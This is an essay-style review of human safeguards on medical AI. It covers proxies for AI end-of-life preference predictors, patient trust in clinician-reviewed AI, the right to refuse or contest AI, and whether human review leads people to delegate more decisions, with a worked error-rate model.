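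Wendler's own design keeps the relative in the decision. As he told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, a clinician could inform the relative that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless the relative has reason to believe otherwise. The relative can redirect the treatment if sure of what the patient would want, or rely on the tool if unsure. In effect the relative holds a veto, so the prediction stands if the relative is too distressed to speak. Such tools might not ease the burden on families, according to Bioethics Today, because a family that believes dialysis would not help has a new conflict to resolve if the algorithm recommends it.

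People who have been proxies want more than a veto. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported the idea of predictors, but a main theme of the interviews was that relatives should determine how decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care. The five who did not support the idea would not use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest that best-interest decisions might be a less controversial place to start using predictors.

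According to experts who conduct or follow the research, no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate as of October 2025 (Belanger, 2025, *Should an AI copy of you help decide*).

### A trial of the three safeguards

No published trial appears to have compared witnesses, relatives and clinicians as safeguards on an AI's end-of-life recommendations. The studies of proxies tested relatives without AI, and the ACPAgent participants only described the safeguards they would like.

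Such a trial could enrol seriously ill people who can still decide for themselves, each with a relative. Each patient would record their wishes with an AI and separately answer a set of scenarios, and the researchers would keep those answers hidden. They would then randomly assign each patient's AI recommendations to have no human check or a check by a witness, a relative or a clinician. The recommendations would take effect only on paper. Because witnesses, relatives and clinicians contribute different things, a single measure would favour one of them.

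| Measure | How to obtain it | Who would probably help most |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the patient's wishes | Compare each final decision with her hidden answer | Relative |
| Errors of fact caught | Plant a wrong prognosis in some recommendations | Clinician |
| Faulty recordings caught | Include staged sessions in which someone answers for the patient | Witness |
| Legitimacy | Ask patients and relatives whether the right person decided | Unknown |
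| Availability | Count how often the person can be reached within an hour | Clinician |

A trial measuring agreement alone would need about 650 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 75%, and more if each patient contributed several decisions. Measuring the relative's catch rate and wrongful override rate would show whether she improved on the AI or replaced its correct predictions with her own wishes.

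Studies of hypothetical decisions made on paper cannot measure grief. To learn whether a relative who signed suffers more or less than one who only received an explanation, researchers would have to follow families through real deaths and interview them months later, as the Melbourne trial did. They would also need a separate group of patients who have no relative to enrol, since a comparison that requires one would exclude these patients, for whom a witness or clinician may be the only safeguard.

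## How a clinician's presence affects patients' trust and choices

Several participants in the Singapore workshops wanted a doctor or a witness to take part in end-of-life decisions. Researchers have to measure how that person's involvement affects the legitimacy of these decisions separately from its effect on their accuracy.

### Measuring legitimacy

No later test can confirm that a decision was legitimate. Researchers have to ask people, and they rarely ask directly whether the right person made the decision in the right way. Instead they use related measures:

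- trust, for example how strongly people agree that they trust the medical decisions in a described consultation
- perceived fairness, which is whether people think the procedure treated them fairly
- choice of care, such as which of two visits they would prefer
- willingness to follow the advice

Patients' trust and choices do not always match. In an experiment described in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), people trusted an AI's reading of a mammogram less than a physician's but were still willing to have a biopsy the AI recommended, presumably to be on the safe side. Another 2026 study reports a different mismatch in its title, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

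Patients' trust and choices also do not always reflect the accuracy of the advice they receive. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, note that patients probably cannot judge medical performance. Their trust in a doctor is associated with her empathy, her communication and how well she knows them, and not directly with her competence. Patients may therefore accept mistaken advice from their own doctor as properly given, and object to correct advice from software that nobody told them about.

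### Choosing between two visits for a rash

Bracic and colleagues surveyed 3,000 US adults online in December 2024. Respondents imagined going to a medical facility with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A staff member directed them to a booth that photographed the rash, and an AI system gave an initial diagnosis. Respondents compared two versions of the visit, chose the one they would prefer, and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Each respondent judged six pairs, for a total of 36,000 judgments of visits.

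The versions varied at random on six attributes: the AI's performance compared with doctors, its training data, whether a clinician was present, whether the FDA had approved it, whether the Mayo Clinic (a prestigious American medical centre) had certified it, and whether the local hospital had certified it.

The main measure is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the chance that respondents choose a visit when one attribute changes, averaged over all the combinations of the other five. Because respondents had to choose one visit from every pair, the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. The effect of a clinician's presence was 18.4 percentage points, so respondents chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so a clinician's presence could not affect the choice.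 These figures imply that when only one visit had a clinician, respondents chose it about 68% of the time.

| Change in the visit | Points added to the chance of being chosen | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI about as good as a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
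| AI about as good as a general practitioner, not worse | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| AI trained on representative data, not no information | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. Respondents treated an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men no differently from one whose training data they knew nothing about.

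Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but that ranking depends on their baseline, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would want to install. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than a clinician's presence does.

People also seem willing to give up some accuracy to have a clinician there. If the effects simply add up, a visit with a clinician and an AI as good as a general practitioner gains 37.5 points over the worst case, while a visit with no clinician and an AI better than a specialist gains 32.5. The study did not test particular combinations, so this comparison is rough. Respondents may also have assumed that the clinician would make the diagnosis more accurate, in which case they would not have thought they were giving up accuracy.

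Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician in their survey as a human in the loop, but respondents learned only whether she was present, not whether she would check the AI's diagnosis, examine the rash herself or just be in the room. Some may have wanted a check on the AI, while others may have wanted somebody to answer questions or notice a different problem. When they explained their first choice, about 23% mentioned the clinician and 26% the AI's performance.

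Real patients may also weigh price and waiting times, but the survey told respondents that all the visits cost the same and did not mention waiting times. Someone who prefers a clinician, other things being equal, might still choose the booth if the clinician had no appointment for three weeks. Bracic and colleagues warn that a strong preference for clinicians limits what AI can do for places that have few of them. One of them, the law professor Nicholson Price, says in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* that health systems should not assume that clinicians will be available, or that they will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI at each visit.

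A rash is a moderate risk, and people who feared cancer might place more value on a clinician or on a very accurate AI. The respondents also knew all six attributes, which hospitals rarely disclose. They were English-speaking members of an online panel describing what they would do, and they might behave differently in a clinic.

### Resistance to medical AI

Every visit in the American survey used AI, so the survey cannot show whether patients would prefer visits without it. Older experiments addressed that question. In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them, a concern called uniqueness neglect. According to Schaffernak and colleagues, that research found that people accepted a physician supported by AI about as readily as a physician alone.

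Later work showed that patients' resistance to medical AI depends on circumstances. Bracic and colleagues cite a study by Frank and others in which people were more likely to prefer an AI's diagnosis if they trusted AI and believed that clinicians would ignore their unique characteristics. Uniqueness neglect can therefore turn patients away from doctors as well as from AI. In a 2023 experiment by Robertson and others, people were much more likely to choose AI when they learned that it was accurate or when their primary care clinician nudged them towards it. Lee and Rich, who focused on Black patients, found that mistrust of medicine generally went with mistrust of medical AI. A clinician's presence may reassure such patients less, because they doubt the clinician too.

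Keeping the doctor in charge does not always prevent a loss of trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment, 1,276 adults rated a physician described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the physician's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points with no mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative AI and 3.16 with diagnostic AI. The differences between the types of AI were not significant.

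### Two German experiments on how the physician uses AI

Schaffernak and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had conflicting results because they grouped different uses of AI together. They ran two vignette experiments in Germany, asking participants to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency, a risk prediction and a follow-up for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Each participant read all four consultations, and the physician either used AI in the same way in each one or never used it.

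The first experiment had 489 participants and used three versions of the vignettes. In one, the physician worked without AI. In another, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina (descriptive support). In the third, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis (diagnostic support). The physician always made the final decision.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Diagnostic support also lowered the physician's perceived trustworthiness, from 5.33 without AI to 4.93, and made people more likely to think the provider would neglect their individual circumstances. But willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly, at 5.55 without AI and 5.42 with diagnostic support.

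When asked what would increase their trust, some participants said the doctor should settle on a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested this by varying whether the physician reviewed the AI's output alongside the images or only after making an independent assessment.

| Physician's use of AI | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
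|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted images, seen together with the originals | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted images, seen after judging | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen together with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after judging | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, having the physician judge first raised trust in the physician's AI-assisted diagnosis by 0.48 points, about 8% of the scale's range. Judging first made almost no difference when the AI only highlighted features. The gap between those two effects was 0.46 points, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the benefit of judging first is statistically clear but might be small. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, judging first also raised willingness to follow the advice by 0.29 points, but this gain was not significant.

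Trust returned to roughly the level without AI when the physician made her own judgment first. Participants trusted the physician's decisions most when AI highlighted the images, and significantly more than when she used no AI. The first experiment had not found that difference. In both experiments, therefore, trust fell when the AI could influence the diagnosis before the physician had formed her own view. Many participants worried in their comments that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, which supports this interpretation.

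The participants' theory of how errors happen is plausible, but there is little evidence that following it improves accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, clinicians who judged first caught no more AI errors. A hospital that adopted the order patients trust could therefore gain their confidence without making fewer mistakes.

The order may also matter only if patients notice that the physician made her assessment before consulting the AI. The physician in the vignettes told the patient her assessment before consulting the AI. One participant said the AI's finding was reassuring only because the doctors had stated their diagnosis beforehand. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 108 of the 850 people who began the second experiment because they answered incorrectly when asked whether the physician had given her assessment first, although including them did not change the main pattern. A radiologist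 who judges first in a reading room, out of the patient's sight, might gain nothing by doing so.

The samples were mostly women, and the average age was about 25. Many participants were employees studying part-time. Two of the four consultations concerned diseases that mainly affect older people. Every vignette ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, which may explain why willingness to follow the advice stayed high. People might have been less willing if the physician had used AI to tell them that nothing was wrong.

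### What patients say about supervision

Interviews and workshops help to explain why people want a human involved. In Alves, Alhussein and colleagues' *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025), 11 people with Parkinson's disease discussed AI in online workshops. One said, "It's always good to know that someone is supervising the decision". This participant expected AI to make diagnosis fairer, because an algorithm works equally for everybody, but still wanted human supervision because it would be frightening to leave health decisions to a machine.

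Another participant thought people would trust AI's decisions more as the results became more accurate, though for now they trust health professionals more. The workshops recruited people who already had a basic understanding of AI, and too few took part to show how common any opinion is. Larger surveys have also found reluctance to rely on AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment decisions.

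### Whether a nominal reviewer is enough

An experiment with written advice contradicts the idea that a hospital needs only to say that a doctor has reviewed the AI's output. The American survey seems to support the idea, because a clinician added 18.4 points even though respondents knew nothing about what she did.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people answers to four patients' questions on subjects such as giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, but the label credited them to a human physician, an AI, or an AI working with a physician. Across two studies with 2,280 participants, people rated the advice as more reliable and empathetic when the label credited the physician alone. They rated advice credited to both no higher than advice credited to the AI alone. The physician's advantage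 was small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first study. In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice if the label mentioned AI.

The answers actually came from a language model, and a physician had edited and checked them. Participants were therefore rating answers that had human oversight, and they rated them highest when the label did not mention the AI. Telling patients that a doctor had checked the AI's answer did not restore the trust lost by mentioning the AI.

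The contrast with the American survey may have several causes. The clinician in the survey was present at the visit and the patient could speak to her, whereas the physician behind the written advice was out of sight, like the reviewer in Google's g-AMIE study. Survey respondents also compared visits with and without a clinician directly, which draws attention to her, while Reis and colleagues showed each participant only one label. And the survey offered no visit without AI, so it could only show whether adding a clinician improved on AI alone. No experiment has varied the reviewer's visibility while keeping everything else the same.

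The wording may matter as well. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that humans would still make the decision. The same clinic could say "a doctor revises the AI's answers" or "your doctor decides, and AI helps her", but the first may sound like a doctor assisting a machine, while the second makes clear that the doctor is in charge.

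A stronger objection to a nominal reviewer, who approves everything, is that she may increase trust in a system without making it more trustworthy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* distinguishes trust, the confidence people place in a system, from trustworthiness, the properties such as reliability that make a system deserve it. A nominal reviewer could even make patients less safe, because someone who believes a doctor has checked a diagnosis has less reason to seek a second opinion.

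Even a diligent reviewer would not always deserve patients' preference. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer raised the error rate of a very good AI from 2% to 3.9%. If patients preferred her as strongly as respondents preferred a clinician in the American survey, about two-thirds would choose the arrangement with nearly twice as many errors.

But patients are mistaken only if they want the clinician there to catch errors. If they want someone to explain the diagnosis, listen to them and answer for the result, a clinician who corrects nothing may still give them that. A hospital can respect their wish by telling them which of these things its clinician does. None of these experiments told participants how often the reviewer caught the AI's mistakes, so it remains unknown whether patients would still prefer a clinician if they knew.

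### The patient's power to refuse or contest

Reviewers and witnesses act on the patient's behalf, but the patient may also want a say. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the AI, and should also ask whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and change it. On this account, a doctor's careful review doesn't make a decision legitimate if the patient had no part in it.

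*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) studied how explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision affect the perceived fairness of loan decisions. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the study found that the ability to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. This may not carry over to hospitals, since a loan applicant has no relationship with the reviewer and understands her own finances better than most patients understand their scans.

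Patients in the focus groups described in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute or correct recommendations they thought were wrong. They were uncomfortable relying on a recommendation without seeing the reasons for it. People also need help to contest an AI's recommendation. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people affected by algorithms in public services wanted help understanding the decision, support while they challenged it, and clarity about who was responsible.

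Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, proposes giving patients the right to know what AI does in their care, to choose or contest its role, and to reach a human who can change the outcome. A patient may refuse AI to get a different process, or contest a recommendation to get a different result. A request for human review falls between the two, since the reviewer may look again and change nothing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* likewise distinguishes a request for human intervention from a request to change the outcome under European data protection law.

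According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, NHS patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is less clear that they could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples. Doctors have traditionally decided how to process samples. A patient might reply that she has the same interest in both decisions, because the analysis determines which treatment doctors offer her.

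Refusing AI can also harm the person who refuses. The pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* collected answers from health professionals and others. Most wanted to respect a refusal even if they thought it unwise, but several doubted that the choice would stay meaningful. If AI became the standard way to read scans, human readers might lose their skill or no longer be available. One respondent feared that consent could shift responsibility for the AI from professionals to patients.

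*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, a 2026 paper on language models, rejects an absolute right to prohibit AI. It considers a refusal strongest when the AI threatens privacy, equitable care or meaningful human oversight, and weaker when the hospital would have to keep separate staff and systems for patients who decline it. That is a reasonable limit on cost, but it means that a patient's claim to care without AI weakens as the hospital comes to depend more on AI, because the alternative becomes more expensive.

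Yu's condition is that a right to refuse needs a clinically reasonable alternative, and existing services differ in whether they offer one. A woman in Britain who declined AI in breast screening could still have two specialists read her mammogram, as the NHS now requires. If a patient declined the software at a remote Tanzanian site with no trained reader, nobody would read her chest X-ray.

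## Whether a human safeguard makes people hand more decisions to AI

A patient who would refuse an AI's decision may accept it if she knows a clinician will check it. The clinician then affects how many decisions the AI makes, as well as the outcomes of those the clinician checks. People who discuss safeguards often fail to distinguish three claims about delegation, which means handing all or part of a decision to another person or an AI: that a safeguard makes people willing to use AI at all, that it makes them hand over more decisions or more important ones, and that it makes them check the AI's work less.

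Suppose a man with high blood pressure won't let software manage his prescriptions on its own, but agrees when a pharmacist reviews its work. A few months later he also lets it adjust his blood thinner, where a wrong dose can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. He stops comparing each new prescription with his own list and leaves that to the pharmacist. Switching to the software helps him if it manages his prescriptions better than he and his doctor did. Letting it adjust the blood thinner makes its errors more dangerous. Dropping his own comparison removes a check that might have caught mistakes the pharmacist would miss.

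The safeguard in this example is another person, but it can also be the delegator's own ability to change the AI's output, as when a doctor edits a draft. Most experiments have studied that ability, and most have used tasks outside medicine.

### Being allowed to change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether some control would overcome algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject even a more accurate algorithm. Participants predicted how real American high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, with a small bonus for accuracy. They saw nine facts about each student and could rely on their own predictions or on a statistical model, which the researchers said was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged if they chose it, while others could alter them within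 limits.

| Study | What participants could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | Nothing | 32% |
| | 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% |
| | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

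Letting participants move a prediction by up to two percentiles raised use of the model almost as much as letting them move it by up to ten, even though the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles. On average, participants moved predictions by only five percentiles when allowed ten, and by 1.3 when allowed two. If patients or doctors behave similarly, a safeguard with almost no power to correct errors could still persuade many of them to use an AI.

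In a third study, with 818 people, the researchers made some participants accept the model's answers in a first round of ten predictions and let others adjust them. Everyone then chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's answers, 30% chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. This is the most direct evidence that having some control leads people to hand over more decisions later. One weakness, which Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants who had to accept the model's answers made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how inaccurate their own judgment was.

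The extra use improved accuracy because the model predicted better than most participants did. Participants risked at most a five-dollar bonus, and a bad prediction harmed no one.

### More use, slightly worse decisions

In *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes*, Goto, Barberio and Saligan (2026) recommend that clinicians keep final responsibility for decisions in the care of seriously ill people. They also warn that putting a human in the loop can make people more likely to accept an algorithm's recommendations without necessarily making decisions more accurate. The evidence they cite is *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), an experiment that did not involve patients or clinicians.

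Sele and Chugunova gave 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, the same task of predicting maths scores. Participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. For one group, the prediction became their final answer, while the other group could change it as much as they liked. The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and being able to change the prediction raised that by seven percentage points.

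Being able to change the prediction made participants' answers slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles when they could change it and 17.4 when they could not, a statistically significant difference. They were also more confident in their answers when they could change the prediction, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

The reviewers in this experiment changed 63% of the model's predictions, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They changed 60% of the predictions that were at least 26 percentiles out, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did change a very bad prediction, they also moved it by less, 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. They had no feedback and no information that the model lacked, so they had little chance of telling which predictions were far off. A hospital that judged its reviewers by how often they edited the AI's output would have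 missed this problem.

Accuracy improved in one experiment and fell in the other because the alternatives to the model differed. In the American studies, participants who turned down the model used their own, less accurate predictions, so persuading them to use it helped. In Zurich, those who turned it down received predictions from an equally accurate person, so using the model more could not improve accuracy and only participants' edits affected it. A remote clinic where patients would otherwise have no test resembles the American case, while a hospital whose specialists already match the AI is closer to the Swiss one.

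Neither experiment tested whether people check less when somebody else is also checking, because each participant was the only reviewer. Each participant was also the only reviewer in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), which found that incorrect support from a supposed AI affected people's judgments of defendants in simulated criminal cases. A direct test would tell only some participants that a second person will review their work, then compare how many errors each group catches.

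### Control, expected correction and shared blame

A safeguard could encourage delegation by leaving people with a sense of control. How much participants could change the model had only a small effect, which supports this explanation. People who mainly wanted to correct errors should have cared whether they could move a prediction by two percentiles or ten. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports that participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human. This also suggests that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself.

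People might also delegate because they expect somebody to correct the AI's mistakes. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, examined this in a field experiment with a large German savings bank that was introducing a new investment in personal loans. A machine-learning model produced investment advice, and bankers revised it and had the final say. Their revisions changed the type of advice without lowering its average quality. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest, made a first choice, saw advice, and then made a final choice. The advice came from the AI alone, from a banker working with AI, or from a banker working with AI but was labelled "human".

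Customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. They also ended up better off, since the advice was good. This is some evidence that a safeguard matters more for more serious decisions, though the customers were choosing how far to follow advice rather than handing over the decision.

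The banker's influence does not seem to come from customers expecting a human to correct the AI. An additional online experiment found no evidence that customers followed the banker because they thought human and AI together gave better advice. They also followed the advice about as closely when the label credited the banker alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people feel relying on a source. If they are right, a banker who corrected nothing might have been equally persuasive. The finding may not carry over to medicine, because in the experiments on written medical advice, readers rated an answer credited to an AI and a physician no higher than one credited to the AI alone.

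The third possible reason is shared blame. A relative who fears making the wrong choice about a ventilator may find it easier to follow an AI if a doctor also signs. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, offer indirect support. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could make a donation decision themselves or delegate it. They were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, and delegating lowered perceived responsibility. But nobody reviewed the delegate's decision, so the experiments cannot show whether people delegate more when a reviewer shares the responsibility.

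Responsibility may matter more to people when a decision could end badly. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found across three studies that people preferred delegating decisions to AI over delegating them to a human, especially when the decisions involved losses. Explaining how the delegate worked increased delegation to humans but not to AI. *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance* partly conflicts with these findings. Its participants strongly preferred a human assistant when good performance earned them money, even if the AI had done better on the task. When poor performance cost them money, they delegated to humans and AI at similar rates.

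The two papers differ on whether people prefer AI or human delegates by default, but in both, the prospect of a loss made people more likely to choose AI. Many medical decisions are about avoiding losses, so patients may be more willing to delegate to AI than their general opinions of it suggest. Neither paper tested AI with a human check, though, and losing part of a payment in an experiment is a poor model of losing a parent.

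### What happens when people can ask for verification

Many people want to use AI but check its output themselves. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) studied 56 people at Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. Each answered seven questions about short videos of everyday activities, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose whether to reject AI for summarising a similar video, use it but verify the output themselves, or delegate the task fully.

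Participants chose verification in 230 of the 392 trials, rejection in 114 and full delegation in 48. Their choices depended strongly on trust:

| Trust in the system | Trials | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |
| All | 392 | 29% | 59% | 12% |

Even at the highest level of trust, more people wanted to verify the AI's output than to delegate fully. But the study offered verification to everyone, so it cannot show how that option affected their willingness to use AI. If the people who chose verification would otherwise have rejected AI, the option raised use from 12% of trials to 71%. If they would otherwise have delegated fully, it only added checking and did not raise use. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, and measuring it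 would require a study that withholds the option from some participants.

Participants also chose stronger forms of delegation as the session went on. The odds of moving to a stronger form rose by about 22% with each task, even after adjustment for trust. Participants may have grown comfortable with the AI or become tired. Chiatti and colleagues call this result exploratory, and they measured only what participants intended to delegate, because nobody handed over any work.

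### Patients, clinicians and proxies as delegators

The closest evidence about patients comes from Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks, including suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms and supporting someone in emotional distress. Each respondent judged one task from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were less willing to automate tasks in physical and mental health than in travel or communication. In written answers, they often wanted AI to do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept final authority.

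That fits the idea that a safeguard makes delegation acceptable, but the survey did not vary the safeguard. People who want final authority might use the AI even without it, or might refuse the AI either way. Trust in the AI, earlier use of AI for the same task and expected savings were all associated with a stronger wish to automate. These associations do not show which came first, because someone may trust a tool more after using it.

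Clinicians also delegate selectively. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which clinicians "negotiated" with an AI's treatment recommendations, adopting some parts and rejecting or postponing others. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey which found that only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions, but it is weak evidence about doctors who now have language models on their phones.

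Some participants in the Singapore workshops wanted ACPAgent as their proxy if a human signed off, which suggests that a safeguard could make some people willing to hand even resuscitation decisions to AI. These participants were not asked whether they would accept the agent without human approval.

Respondents to the American survey about a rash preferred visits that included a clinician, which is indirect evidence that a clinician makes AI-based care more attractive. No medical experiment appears to have randomly varied human review and then counted how many decisions patients, clinicians or relatives handed over to AI. Utah's prescription pilot could come close, because different classes of drug should lose full physician review at different times. If the state told patients who was checking their renewals, it could see whether requests dropped for the classes that had lost full review,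 and whether patients answered the safety questions more carefully.

### How extra delegation changes the number of errors

A safeguard that catches errors can still leave patients exposed to more errors overall if it leads people to delegate many more decisions to AI. In an invented example, a clinician working alone errs in 6% of cases and an AI errs in 10%. Clinicians delegate 20% of their cases to the AI without a safeguard and 70% with a reviewer in place.

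Before the reviewer arrives, the AI's cases contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2 points to the total error rate and the clinicians' own cases contribute 0.8 × 6% = 4.8 points, which makes 6.8%. With the reviewer, the clinicians' cases contribute 0.3 × 6% = 1.8 points. The AI's cases contribute 0.7 × 10% = 7 points, less the share c of those errors that the reviewer catches:

total error rate = 7% × (1 − c) + 1.8%

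If she catches 20% of the AI's errors, the total rises from 6.8% to 7.4%. If she catches half, it falls to 5.3%. The total stays at 6.8% when c is 2/7, or about 29%. The table compares these results with what the same reviewer would achieve if clinicians had kept delegating only 20% of cases.

| Share of AI errors caught | Total errors if delegation stays at 20% | Total errors if delegation rises to 70% |
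|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| 29% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

If clinicians delegated no more cases than before, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors would lower the total error rate from 6.8% to 6.4%. The extra delegation instead raises it above 6.8%. A reviewer who catches between 29% and 40% leaves patients better off than with no reviewer, but worse off than if clinicians had not delegated more. Above 40%, the reviewed AI errs less often than a clinician working alone, so each additional case that clinicians hand over reduces errors. In the experiments that planted AI errors, clinicians caught between 20% and 83% of them, a range that extends below and above both thresholds.

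For any figures, the break-even catch rate depends on the AI's error rate A, the clinician's error rate H, and the delegated share before (d₀) and after (d₁) the reviewer arrives:

break-even catch rate = (d₁ − d₀)(A − H) / (d₁ × A)

If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, delegating more decisions to it reduces total errors even if the reviewer catches none of its mistakes. For example, if the AI errs in 3% of cases and the clinician in 6%, raising delegation from 20% to 70% would reduce total errors from 5.4% to 3.9% with no corrections.

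The calculation leaves out wrongful overrides. If the reviewer wrongly changed 2% of the AI's correct outputs in the first example, she would add about 1.3 points to the total, and the break-even catch rate would rise from 29% to about 47%. The calculation also treats delegated cases as typical. If clinicians delegate mainly easy cases, the AI's error rate will be below 10%. If they delegate the cases that puzzle them, errors may be more common and harder for a reviewer to notice.

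The reviewer would also need to catch a larger share of errors if clinicians did less checking themselves. Suppose clinicians caught 30% of the AI's errors on delegated cases before the reviewer arrived, which would make the starting total 6.2%. If they then stopped checking, she would need to catch about 37% of the errors to keep the total at 6.2%.

### Risk compensation after other safety measures

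Researchers in road safety and public health call a similar problem risk compensation. People who feel better protected may take more risks, which cancels part of the protection. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because people in safer cars drove more dangerously and harmed more pedestrians. In a later study of Munich taxis, those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers saw the drivers with anti-lock brakes taking more risks.

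Other safety measures led to little or no extra risk-taking. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. It found that seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. Some parents and politicians feared that vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus, which spreads through sex and can cause cervical cancer, would encourage sexual activity. Bednarczyk and colleagues (2012) followed about 1,400 girls and found no increase in pregnancies, sexually transmitted infections or requests for contraception among those who had the vaccine at 11 or 12.

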